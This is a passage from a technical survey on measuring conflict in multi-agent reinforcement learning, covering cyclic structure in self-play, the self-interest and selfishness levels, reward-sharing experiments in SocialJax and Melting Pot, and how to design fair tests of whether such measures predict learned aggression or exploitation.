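In the human chess data, Sanjaya and colleagues found that the same procedure converged with populations of 50 or more, and the largest clusters were not much bigger than 50. They caution that the required population doesn't always match the size of the largest cluster. The simulations only picked agents from a finished table and didn't train any, so the result is not a recommendation to use a population of 50 when training a chess program.

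Experiments with real learning mostly agree that more varied opponents help:

- Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Training against the last ten opponents instead of only the last one reduced three-way cycles by 77%.
- In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulation of badminton, later agents usually beat earlier ones, with some exceptions. Sampling opponents more broadly delayed the point at which self-play appeared to stop improving.
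- *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained agents for competitive Pokémon with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams of Pokémon. Match results became more transitive as the number of teams increased, but no training method was clearly the best.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three versions of PSRO, which repeatedly trains new agents against a growing population. Self-play performed worst in Blotto and a related game when they judged it by its final agent. When they kept all its agents, it slightly outperformed two of the PSRO versions in Blotto. Some of its disadvantage there came from discarding earlier agents that could still beat particular opponents.

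A high transitive share does not guarantee progress. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that self-play can stall in a transitive game if learning gets stuck at a local optimum or the agent's network can't represent a better policy. More opponents may not help with either problem, so an analyst who sees training stall should check for cycles before adding opponents.

### Does cyclic structure predict exploitation?

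The split can't measure how opposed the players' interests are, because it applies only to games in which those interests are completely opposed. An analyst could convert a mixed-motive game to this form by recording only who scored more, but that would remove the players' common interest. A defector outscores a cooperator by 5 to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and by 3 to 0 in the stag hunt. Both games would look purely transitive, with defection as the stronger strategy, even though the best reply to a cooperator in the stag hunt is to cooperate.

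Cyclic structure could still be relevant to exploitation, because it rewards strategies that beat a particular opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with several sets of rock, paper and scissors agents, some of which win more decisively than others. Any two of these sets tie when each mixes its agents evenly. But against an opponent that only plays rock, the more decisive version of paper gains more. The size of the cyclic component shows this difference, while the transitive share doesn't, because it is 0 for every set.

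Kumar and colleagues provide some experimental evidence from the game Core War, where they evolved programs that each trained against a single human-written opponent. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%. Programs that trained against a growing list of earlier opponents became more general. The game was the same, so the narrow specialisation came from the choice of training opponents. A test of the measure would need to compare a more cyclic game with a less cyclic one, which this experiment did not do.

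Exploitation in Core War is also narrower than exploitation in social dilemmas. A Core War program has no way to cooperate, and its only task is to crash the opponent. Learning to find an opponent's weakness there doesn't show that an agent would take advantage of a partner when both could gain from cooperating.

Training agents to exploit others can also create cyclic structure. AlphaStar's training included "exploiters", agents that looked for weaknesses in the others, and Czarnecki and colleagues report that cycles began to appear as these agents joined the population. If an analyst finds many cycles among trained agents, the cycles may result from exploitation the agents have already learned.

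## Measuring how much reward sharing would end the dilemma

If each player in the prisoner's dilemma received part of its partner's payoff, a player who exploited its partner would share the partner's loss, and with enough sharing, exploitation would no longer be worthwhile. The amount of sharing needed measures how much individual and group interests conflict without it. The self-interest level expresses this amount as the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation is still the better choice for all.

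### Reward exchange

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define reward exchange as a rule by which each agent keeps a fixed share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i ends up with

r_i′ = s·r_i + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

At s = 1 the agents share nothing. At s = 1/n each agent receives an equal share of the group's total reward, so it does best by maximising that total. The self-interest level, s*, therefore lies between 1/n and 1, and a lower value means a harder dilemma.

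Sharing changes the running prisoner's dilemma as follows:

| | No sharing | Each keeps 0.7 | Each keeps 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 1.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 3.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.6. Against a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.8. Both conditions hold only when s is below 0.6, so the self-interest level of this game is 0.6 (own calculation). When each player keeps 0.7 of its reward (s = 0.7), the game is Chicken, because each player does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector.

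For any symmetric two-player dilemma, s* is the smallest of (R − S)/(T − S), (T − P)/(T − S) and 1. In the orchard example, s* is 0.7 for Graze and Strip. If the only policies are Wander and Graze, s* is 1 because grazing is already the best choice without any sharing (own calculations).

A linear public good has an even simpler answer. A player who contributes one unit loses 1 − α, and each of the others gains α. After the exchange, the contributor's payoff changes by

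s(α − 1) + (1 − s)α = α − s,

so contributing is worthwhile when s is below α, and the self-interest level equals α (own derivation). The four-player public good with α = 0.75 has a level of 0.75, so it counts as a harder problem than the harmless orchard table, whose level is 1. The competitiveness index ranked these two games the other way round.

With α fixed at 0.5, the self-interest level is 0.5 whether there are four players or a hundred, whereas the competitiveness index falls as the group grows. The level does fall with group size if a pool multiplies contributions by a fixed k and divides the result equally among n players. In that case α is k/n, so doubling the group halves the level.

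A single threshold can also hide intermediate outcomes. Willis and colleagues describe a public good in which the pool multiplies the first part of each contribution by a larger factor than the rest. With four players and factors of 3 and 2, players contribute the first part once s is below 0.75 and everything once it is below 0.5 (own calculation). Reporting only the level of 0.5 would miss the partial cooperation that occurs with less sharing, when s is between 0.5 and 0.75.

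### Comparing groups of different sizes

Because the lowest possible value of s depends on n, it helps to convert it into the weight an agent gives to one other agent's reward relative to its own:

w = (1 − s)/[(n − 1)s].

The weight w is 0 with no sharing and 1 with a team reward, whatever the group size. Ending the dilemma requires a weight of 0.67 in the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game with α = 0.5, it requires 0.33 with four players but only 0.01 with a hundred, because each contribution then benefits so many players (own calculations). In the public goods game, the required weight also equals the smallest discount factor at which players can sustain full contributions by threatening to stop contributing. Both s and w are worth reporting because they can change differently as a group grows.

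### Calculating the level from a Schelling diagram

An analyst who has the curves C(x) and D(x) can calculate the level without training agents to share. If x of the other players cooperate, switching from defection to cooperation costs a player K = D(x) − C(x) and changes the others' combined payoff by

B = x[C(x) − C(x − 1)] + (n − 1 − x)[D(x + 1) − D(x)].

With sharing, the switch is worthwhile when s is below B/[B + (n − 1)K]. The self-interest level is the smallest value of this fraction over all x where a player gains by defecting, provided B is positive there (own derivation). In the prisoner's dilemma, the fraction is 0.6 when the partner cooperates (K = 2, B = 3) and 0.8 when the partner defects (K = 1, B = 4).

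Noise matters here, because B depends on differences between neighbouring points on the curves, and the result depends on the least favourable x.

### Sharing only with the agents who matter

Equal sharing can make players give away more of their reward than necessary. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a player either gains 1 by defecting or gives the others a total of 3 by cooperating. In the first game, the other two players split the 3. In the second, it all goes to the next player in a circle. Equal sharing resolves both games if each player keeps no more than 0.6 of their own reward. But in the circle game, each player can keep 0.75 if they share only with the player whose cooperation benefits them.

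This larger value is called the general self-interest level, and a linear program calculates it by searching all the ways of dividing rewards. In the circle it stays at 0.75 for any number of players, whereas the level under equal sharing falls to 1/3 with seven players. The difference between the two levels shows whether the conflict is concentrated between particular agents. The calculation is slow for large groups, taking 86 seconds for 17 players in one test game and roughly three times as long with each extra player.

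### The selfishness level and the price of anarchy

An older measure adds a bonus to each player's payoff instead of redistributing rewards. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) sets this bonus to *a* times the group's total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest *a* at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a pure equilibrium. In the running prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains a player 2 and lowers the group's total by 1, so the selfishness level is 2/1 = 2. At that level, each player weights its partner's reward *a*/(1 + *a*) = 0.67 times as much as its own, the same ratio as at a self-interest level of 0.6.

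The two measures disagree when fear is the main obstacle. The selfishness level only requires mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, while the self-interest level requires cooperation to be better whatever the others do. The stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 therefore has a selfishness level of 0 but a self-interest level of 2/3. The stricter requirement is more useful for agents that may already have learned to defect, because they may not find a cooperative equilibrium even if one exists.

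*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that the same problem can remain after sharing. For two-player dilemmas with S = 0 and T > R, the selfishness level is (T − R)/(2R − T). If P is larger than T − R, however, a bonus of that size turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For example, with T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 1.5 and S = 0, the selfishness level corresponds to each player keeping 0.86 of their reward, but cooperation is always the better choice only if they keep less than 0.57 (own calculation).

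The price of anarchy measures how much the group loses by dividing the highest possible total payoff by the total in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 6/2 = 3. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any price of stability above 1, so a dilemma can cause a large loss but be easy to resolve, or the reverse. In the public goods game with α = 0.5, the price of anarchy rises from 2 with four players to 50 with a hundred, but the self-interest level doesn't change (own calculation).

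The price of anarchy also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma lowers it from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18, while the selfishness and self-interest levels stay the same. This matters in training environments, where designers often add constant rewards or penalties that don't affect the conflict.

Neither sharing measure works for zero-sum games. The players' total reward never changes, so sharing can't give them a reason to raise it, and the self-interest level is undefined because no choice benefits the group. The selfishness level is infinite for matching pennies, but 0 for any zero-sum game that has a pure equilibrium, since every outcome has the same total. If a designer rewards players of the prisoner's dilemma for their own score minus the other's, the selfishness level therefore drops from 2 to 0 (own calculation), even though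 the players no longer have a common interest. An analyst should check that cooperation raises the total before using either measure.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that replaces the total payoff with a measure of fairness, the sum of the logarithms of the players' payoffs, which penalises outcomes that leave one player with very little. The weight each player must give to the other's result is then log(T/R)/log(R/S). This requires positive payoffs, so the running prisoner's dilemma needs a constant added to every payoff, and the weight depends on that constant. Adding 1 gives a weight of 0.29 and adding 10 gives 0.55 (own calculations). However, multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant does not affect anyone's choices under this method, which is useful when the players' rewards are in different units.

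### Estimating the level in a Markov game

For games played over many steps, Roesch and colleagues propose finding the states in which the players face a dilemma, calculating the selfishness level in each, and taking the highest, so a single state with a strong temptation determines the value for the whole game. The calculation was too complex for Clean Up and a harvesting game, so they chose the bonus by hand. A bonus of a = 100 noticeably improved the group's results, but it makes each agent weight every other agent's reward 0.99 times as much as its own, which is almost a team reward. The experiment therefore shows that a lot of sharing helps, but it doesn't show how much is needed.

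Willis and colleagues estimate the threshold through training:

1. Train one agent alone, then add agents one at a time until the environment is full. Each agent learns from its own reward.
2. Introduce reward exchange and continue training the same agents, lowering s in stages until they have a team reward.
3. Repeat the whole process with several random seeds, and record the group's total reward at the end of each stage.
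4. Find the value of s with the highest mean total. Compare the other values with it using a one-sided Dunnett's test, a method for comparing several groups with one reference group.
5. Take the largest s whose mean is not significantly lower than the best.

The aim is to find the least reward sharing that matches the welfare agents achieve with a team reward. Since a team reward can make learning harder, the target in practice is the highest welfare agents achieve at any level of sharing.

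Starting with selfish agents makes the test more demanding. If agents that have learned to overharvest start to harvest less once they share enough of their rewards, cooperation probably doesn't depend on favorable starting behavior. Adding agents gradually also gives them time to learn how the environment works, which reduces the risk of mistaking incompetence for selfishness.

Willis and colleagues used five seeds and trained for 9,000 episodes, or 18 million steps, at every stage. Each agent had its own neural network, and they set the significance threshold at 0.1. These are the results near the thresholds, for seven agents, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets:

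| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest, total reward | p-value | Clean Up, total reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | <0.01 |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | best |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | | | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At s = 0.29, an agent keeps 29% of its reward and gives each of the other six agents about 12%. In a third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing did not raise the total.

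In Commons Harvest, average total reward almost doubled between 0.33 and 0.29, and the standard deviation fell from 171 to 45 because all five runs preserved the apples. Clean Up improved more gradually. Before sharing, three agents in one recorded run cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left to eat once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one agent cleaned full-time and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples.

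The difference between the two estimates is less certain. With the more common significance threshold of 0.05, the result for Clean Up at s = 0.29 would no longer count as worse than the best, and both environments would have the same estimated range. Noise also biases this procedure toward making an environment appear easier. Fewer seeds or more variable training make it harder to show that a result is worse, so the procedure accepts a larger s.

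The estimate also depends on where training starts. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only trained alone, the agents learned to cooperate even at a value of s slightly above the estimated range, although more slowly. The estimate therefore describes how much sharing it takes to change agents that are already selfish, and new agents may need less.

### The sharing needed in nine environments

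Guo and colleagues trained agents in each SocialJax environment with five amounts of reward sharing, expressed as a weight w from 0 (individual rewards) to 1 (a team reward). The weight needed is the smallest w with a mean return of at least 95% of the best. The last column is the selfish agents' return divided by the best return (own calculation).

| Environment | w = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Weight needed | Selfish return as share of best |
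|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 | 21% |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 | 20% |
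| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 | 16% |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 | 21% |

Coop Mining needs the least reward sharing. Its agents can mine iron alone for a reward of 1 or join others to mine gold for 8 each. Gift Refinement needs a full team reward. An agent can give away tokens, which triple in number when another agent receives them, but the recipient doesn't have to give anything back.

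If the measure predicts learned conflict, selfish agents should do worse in environments that need more sharing, and they generally do. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, is about −0.63 (own calculation). With only nine environments, this is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p ≈ 0.07). Three of the nine are also versions of the same harvesting game, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from nine independent environments.

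Small choices about how to set the threshold change the correlation. Harvest: Open returned 393 at a weight of 0.75, just below the 399 it needed. If it had qualified at that weight, the correlation would be −0.59. If the benchmark were 95% of the team-reward return rather than of the best return, Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena would need a weight of only 0.25, and the correlation would be −0.43 (own calculations).

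Clean Up is the outlier, and without it the correlation is about −0.91 (own calculation). Selfish agents in SocialJax's version earn nothing, the worst result of the nine, yet a weight of 0.25 reaches 71% of the best return. Both can be true because the game needs at least three cleaners. With fewer, everyone earns nothing, but cleaning benefits so many agents that a modest interest in the others' rewards can make it worthwhile.

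Removing Clean Up just because it doesn't fit the pattern would be a mistake. The return from selfish play, as a share of the best return, is close to the inverse of the price of anarchy, and Apt and Schäfer proved that this kind of loss from selfish play need not match the amount of reward sharing needed to end the dilemma. Other environments in which production stops when there are too few contributors might also not fit the pattern.

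The self-interest level can also change while selfish behaviour stays the same. Giving each player in the prisoner's dilemma an extra 10 whenever its partner cooperates raises the level from 0.6 to 0.87 (own calculation), because cooperation now helps the partner much more. But a selfish player in a single round still defects. For such players, the level indicates whether a game has a dilemma, but not how much they will defect. Any finer prediction has to come from repeated play, learning, or agents that already care about one another.

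### Measuring the outcome in order to predict it

An analyst who follows the training procedure for Commons Harvest sees selfish agents strip the orchard before getting a number. The complete procedure has seven stages without reward sharing and nine with it, so one environment takes about 1.4 billion steps across five seeds. Training only the selfish agents takes less than half of that (own calculation). For predicting how those agents will behave, running them is more direct and takes less compute.

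The SocialJax correlation has a related problem, because both rankings are calculated from the same returns. If selfish agents already reached 95% of the best return, the weight needed would be 0 by definition. Some of the agreement between the rankings is therefore built into the calculation.

Clean Up shows that the measure adds information to the selfish return about how agents respond when their rewards change. That information could still predict something the analyst has not yet observed. For example, an analyst could estimate the level of sharing needed with one learning algorithm and use it to forecast the behaviour of another.

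Calculating the level from a Schelling diagram of scripted policies avoids more of the circularity, because no agent has to learn to be selfish first. But the scripts may still omit the strategy that the agents eventually learn, as the orchard table did when it left out Strip.

### Different estimates for the same game

The two studies can be compared by converting their results to the weight w. For seven agents, the estimates of Willis and colleagues correspond to about 0.5 for Clean Up and 0.4 for Commons Harvest. In the study by Guo and colleagues, Clean Up also needs 0.5, but Harvest: Open needs 1. Harvesting is slightly easier than Clean Up in the first study but one of the two hardest of nine dilemmas in the second.

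The rule for choosing the threshold explains only part of this. Harvest: Open came so close to qualifying at a weight of 0.75 that it might have passed a significance test, but at 0.5 its return was only 67% of the best. Applying the 95% rule to the results of Willis and colleagues changes neither of their estimates (own calculations).

The environments and the training also differed. Willis and colleagues used the version of Commons Harvest from Melting Pot, an earlier suite of multi-agent environments. Their version had four large and two small patches of apples, and episodes lasted 2,000 steps. SocialJax has its own maps and uses episodes of 1,000 steps. In SocialJax, an apple regrows with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three others are nearby, 0.005 if there are two and 0.001 if there is one. Patch sizes and regrowth rates affect how much a greedy agent harms the others,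 and episode length affects how long that harm lasts.

Guo and colleagues also trained one network for all agents in their main experiments, while Willis and colleagues trained separate networks and started from selfish behaviour. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their results don't show which one caused the difference. The agreement on Clean Up could be partly luck, since SocialJax tested no weights between 0.25 and 0.5.

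One reply to this objection is that an estimate should change when the environment changes. A map with small, exposed patches may be a harder dilemma than one with large patches, even if both games are called Harvest. But this reply covers only changes to the environment. If a shared network or a different starting point changes the estimate, the estimate also depends on the training method.

Before comparing published levels, an analyst should therefore check the map, regrowth rates, episode length, training method and number of agents. Even the number of agents can be unclear. The SocialJax paper lists five agents for Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena in one place and four in another. At a weight of 0.5, each agent would keep 0.33 of its reward in a group of five and 0.40 in a group of four (own calculation).

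## Setting up a test of whether a measure predicts conflict

SocialJax used the same returns to calculate both how much sharing each environment needed and how much harm selfish play did, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. A fair test requires calculating the measure first, without using the behaviour it is meant to predict, and then training agents to check the prediction.

### The procedure

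1. Fix the measure. Write down the formula, the policies that will fill the payoff table, the weights of the cells and the direction of the prediction. Calculate the value for every environment before any of the training runs to be predicted.
2. Choose the conduct to count. Name one main count, such as beam hits per episode, and treat any others as secondary.
3. Choose the environments. The measure should vary widely across them, and should not simply rise and fall with the number of players or the length of an episode.
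4. Hold the rest constant. Use the same learning algorithm, network and number of training runs everywhere. If some games take longer to learn, set a common rule for when to stop.
5. Train the agents, count the conduct, and compare the measure's predictions with those of a simple baseline.

One baseline that takes little compute is the correlation between the players' rewards when everyone acts at random. It needs no trained policies, so a measure that does need them should predict conduct better. One way to compare the two is to leave out one environment, fit the relationship between each measure and conduct on the others, and predict conduct in the one left out. The analyst repeats this for each environment and compares the average errors. A second baseline is to predict the average conduct every time.

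### Counting aggression, exploitation and failure to cooperate

Aggression means attacks, such as tagging a rival out of the game. Counting hits is better than counting shots. Dividing the number of hits by the number of steps with a target in range keeps a crowded map from looking more hostile just because agents have more chances to attack.

Exploitation means gaining at a cooperator's expense, so measuring it requires a partner who cooperates. An analyst can pair the trained agent with a fixed cooperator, then replace the agent with a second cooperator and compare both players' payoffs. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 5 instead of the replacement's 3, and its partner earns 0 instead of 3. Two defectors who only meet each other show no exploitation by this test, because neither has a cooperator to exploit.

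Failure to cooperate is the amount by which the group's joint return falls short of the best possible total. In the same game, mutual defection produces a total of 2 and the best total is 6, so the group loses 4. The best total is rarely known in a Markov game, so the analyst has to use the highest total that any trained group has reached. Agents can lose a lot of joint return without attacking anyone, for instance by stripping an orchard.

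Guo and colleagues gave each SocialJax environment its own count, because return alone doesn't fully describe how agents behave:

| Environment | What the count records | Closest kind of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Coins collected in the agent's own colour | Exploitation, in reverse |
| Harvest (three versions) | Apples left on the map | Failure to cooperate |
| Clean Up | River tiles cleaned | Failure to cooperate |
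| Coop Mining | Gold mined | Failure to cooperate |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten, which reward everyone except the eater | Failure to cooperate |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received from others | Failure to cooperate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Cooperative resources collected | Exploitation or failure to cooperate |

None of these is a count of attacks, and they have no common unit. A test across environments could rescale each one so that agents with a team reward score 0 and random agents score 1, but the scale would then depend on how well both groups play.

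The Coins count also leaves out the harmful act, which is taking coins in the partner's colour. Agents with individual rewards collected about 101 coins in their own colours, compared with 164 under a common reward. Each coin adds 1 to the joint return if it is in the taker's own colour and subtracts 1 if it is in the partner's. The joint return of 39 under individual rewards therefore implies that the agents took about 62 coins in each other's colours, or 38% of the coins they collected (own calculation, assuming that both averages describe the same training runs). That percentage measures exploitation more directly than the published count.

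In the Harvest games, the count of apples left on the map has to be read together with the return, because a high count can mean that agents are not harvesting at all. In Harvest: Open, agents with an altruistic reward left about 38 apples and agents with a common reward left 24, but the altruistic agents' return was only 255, compared with 420 for the common-reward agents. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others to pick, and in extreme cases nobody picks any.

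Attack counts can be misleading even when every attack does harm. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained agents in a version of Harvest where an agent loses 1 reward for firing and 50 for being hit. They linked the agents in a network and, in one condition, added the rewards of each agent's neighbours to its own. They measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired.

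In a five-agent network called House, the two agents with the most neighbours had average aggressiveness scores of about 20 each at the end of training, and the other three scored 5, 6 and 18. In most of the networks, the best-connected agents were among the most aggressive but collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca conclude that these agents were cooperating, because they gave up reward to punish agents that were depleting the apples their neighbours depended on.

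In the star network, one hub is linked to four outer agents. The hub learned to punish in only two of five training runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately to get more apples for themselves, and the star had the lowest collective return of all the networks. A high firing count can therefore come from protection or from selfish competition.

The evidence for protection is indirect, because the main results don't show which agents were hit. An agent that fires often and collects few apples might be protecting the apples or just wasting time. It would help to record what each target was doing before it was hit, and to retrain the group with the beam disabled. If the apples then ran out sooner, the firing had probably protected them. The agents were also rewarded for their neighbours' gains, so the result may not hold for agents rewarded only for their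 own.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Counting conduct only among agents that trained together can also hide how each policy would behave with other partners. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that an agent's return against its training partners measures the pair rather than the agent's own policy, except in games where everyone receives the same payoff. Suppose two agents earn 3 each per round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They might cooperate unconditionally, or each might cooperate only until the other defects. Their returns are the same in both cases, but against a partner who always defects, an unconditional cooperator would earn 0 per round, while a conditional one would soon earn 1.

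The standard evaluation for zero-sum games is exploitability, which is how far a policy falls short of the game's value against the opponent best able to beat it. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper always beats it. For cooperative games, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. A low score shows that the agents relied on arbitrary conventions that only their own partners knew. In a mixed-motive game, low cross-play returns could come from either hostility or mismatched conventions, so an analyst needs to test agents with partners whose behaviour is known.

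*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) provides a protocol for such a test. Researchers train a *focal population* in an environment, then test it in the same environment with a *background population* that was absent from training. Because the map and rules stay the same, any change in behavior comes from the new co-players. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.

Visitor and resident modes test different abilities. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a cooking game in which, in visitor mode, one focal agent joins three cooks who each try to do every task themselves. The focal agent has to notice that they aren't coordinating and work independently too. In resident mode, three focal agents have to keep cooperating while one such cook gets in their way.

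A test of learned conflict should use a background population that includes at least a reliable cooperator, a constant defector and a partner who reciprocates. Du and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to cooperate with like-minded strangers and still resist exploitation. Defection is therefore a sensible response to the defector but exploitation when the partner is the cooperator.

The standard Melting Pot score isn't enough to tell them apart, because it averages only the focal agents' returns, and a visiting focal agent can score well at the background agents' expense. An analyst should also record the background agents' returns and compare them with what the same agents earn when a cooperator replaces the visitor.

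### How a test can go wrong

Skill is easy to mistake for a social trait. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest in which agents from 23 teams were tested in 51 unseen scenarios. Each scenario was labelled with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. The top entries stood out most in scenarios that required none of the abilities in the analysis, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity. The winning entry used a policy hand-written for each environment. The contest score would therefore have been a poor measure of cooperativeness.

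The same mistake can make a clumsy agent look peaceful because its shots miss. An analyst can detect it by checking whether measured hostility also rises with performance on tasks that involve no other players. In a shooting game, the analyst can have each agent fire at targets that aren't players and compare hit rates.

Some actions that look like attacks harm no one. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect cooperative or defecting tokens and then zap another agent to start an exchange. If both hold only cooperative tokens, each earns a reward of 3. Counting zaps as aggression would therefore make the most active cooperators look the most hostile. Checking the target's reward avoids this error, since a real attack should leave the target worse off than if it had been left alone.

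When environments differ in several ways at once, something other than competitiveness may explain differences in conflict. Suppose conflict is greater in games with a higher competitiveness index, but those games also have more players. The index depends partly on the number of players, and crowding could cause conflict by itself. The analyst should check whether the number of players, the episode length or the map size predicts conflict as well as the index does. If one does, the test can't show that competitiveness explains the conflict.

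A test with too few environments gives weak evidence even if the measure agrees perfectly with conflict. If a measure ranks four environments in exactly the order of their conflict, the two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.08. Detecting a true correlation of 0.6 with 80% probability takes about 20 environments (own calculations). More training runs make each environment's average more precise but don't increase the number of environments being compared.

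The last error is to choose the measure after seeing the results. An analyst who tries five measures on three kinds of conduct runs 15 tests. If none of the measures predicts conduct and the tests are independent, at least one test will still pass the 0.05 threshold 54% of the time (own calculation). A relationship found this way usually disappears in new environments, so it's worth setting some aside when choosing the measure and testing it on those afterward.

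The contest analysis shows how this can happen in careful work. Tešić and colleagues started with 16 labels for what the scenarios required. They removed duplicates, along with labels that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a requirement should make a task harder. Scores predicted from the remaining seven labels were more accurate than a mean-score baseline for most entries. But they had used the scores to select the labels, and they split the data by blocks of episodes instead of by scenario, so the same scenario could appear in both the training and test data. The result shows that the labels help predict further episodes in known scenarios, which is easier than predicting scores in a new scenario.

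### Five games that separate the measures

Small games are useful for a first test because an analyst can choose payoffs on which the measures disagree. The design below starts with the running prisoner's dilemma and makes four variants:

- *Swapped* exchanges the two lone outcomes, so a lone cooperator gets 5 and a lone defector gets 0.
- *Wreck* adds the option that gives both players −10 if one uses it and −20 if both do.
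- *Three attacks* replaces defection with three attacks that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. Any attack earns 5 against a cooperator, who gets 0. Between two attackers the winner gets 3 and the loser −1, or 1 each for a draw.
- *Bonus* gives each player an extra 10 whenever its partner cooperates.

The table gives each measure's value and the behavior it would predict if used as a forecast. The last column gives the joint return lost per round if both players follow their own single-round incentives (own calculations).

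| Game | CCI | Potentialness | Self-interest level | Joint return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.85, much conflict | 1, play settles | 0.60, a dilemma | 4 |
| Swapped | 0.85, much conflict | 1, play settles | 1, no dilemma | 0 |
| Wreck | 0.02, almost no conflict | 0.89, play settles | 0.60, a dilemma | 4 |
| Three attacks | 0.86, much conflict | 0.32, play keeps changing | 0.60, a dilemma | 4 |
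| Bonus | 0.61, moderate conflict | 1, play settles | 0.87, a milder dilemma | 24 |

Comparing the prisoner's dilemma with Swapped tests the self-interest level, because the other two measures are the same for both games. In Swapped, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. If agents defect in the first game and cooperate in the second, the index does not capture the difference. The result also depends on which conduct is counted as conflict, because cooperating in Swapped lowers the partner's payoff by 1 or 2. Counting every act that lowers a partner's payoff would register conflict in each round, even though both agents get 3, which gives the highest total.

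Wreck mainly tests the index. The index predicts almost no conflict here, and that prediction is wrong if agents learn to avoid the Wreck option and then defect as often as in the original game.

The three-attack game tests potentialness, because the other two measures barely change. Potentialness predicts that agents will keep switching between attacks. The analyst can check this by recording how often their preferred attack changes. But the pair loses 4 per round whichever attacks they use, so correctly predicting unstable play would not mean predicting more harm. Agents also start with three ways to attack and only one way to cooperate. A control game with three identical attacks, each earning 1 against any other attack, shows whether that alone affects learning. Its potentialness is 1 and its self-interest level is still 0.60 (own calculation).

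Bonus shows why the analyst must decide in advance which count of conflict is the main one. In a single round, selfish agents should defect as often as in the prisoner's dilemma, so if the test counts defections, both the index and the self-interest level wrongly predict less conflict. If the test counts lost joint return, their predictions are further off, because mutual defection now reduces the pair's joint return by 24 instead of 4.

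Those two measures have a better chance of predicting conflict when agents play repeatedly and can see the previous round. The threat of permanent mutual defection can then sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.14 in Bonus, or at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, Wreck and Three attacks (own calculations). At a discount factor of 0.3, the index predicts the least conflict in Wreck, while the self-interest level predicts less conflict in Bonus than in Wreck. Training 20 pairs of agents on each game would show which measure ranks Bonus and Wreck correctly, provided the agents learn to use such threats.

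The design can't show whether the index predicts conflict better than the random-play baseline. In all five games the players have symmetric roles, so the correlation of their rewards under random play is 1 − 2 × CCI, and the two forecasts are the same. The forecasts can differ in a Markov game, where random agents may hardly affect one another while the trained policies in a payoff table compete for the same apples. So a measure that passes in the small games still needs to be tested in larger ones.

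### Published tests across environments

A limited search found no study that relates a formal index to learned aggression or cooperation across many reinforcement-learning environments. Most of the closest published work lacks only one part of the test.

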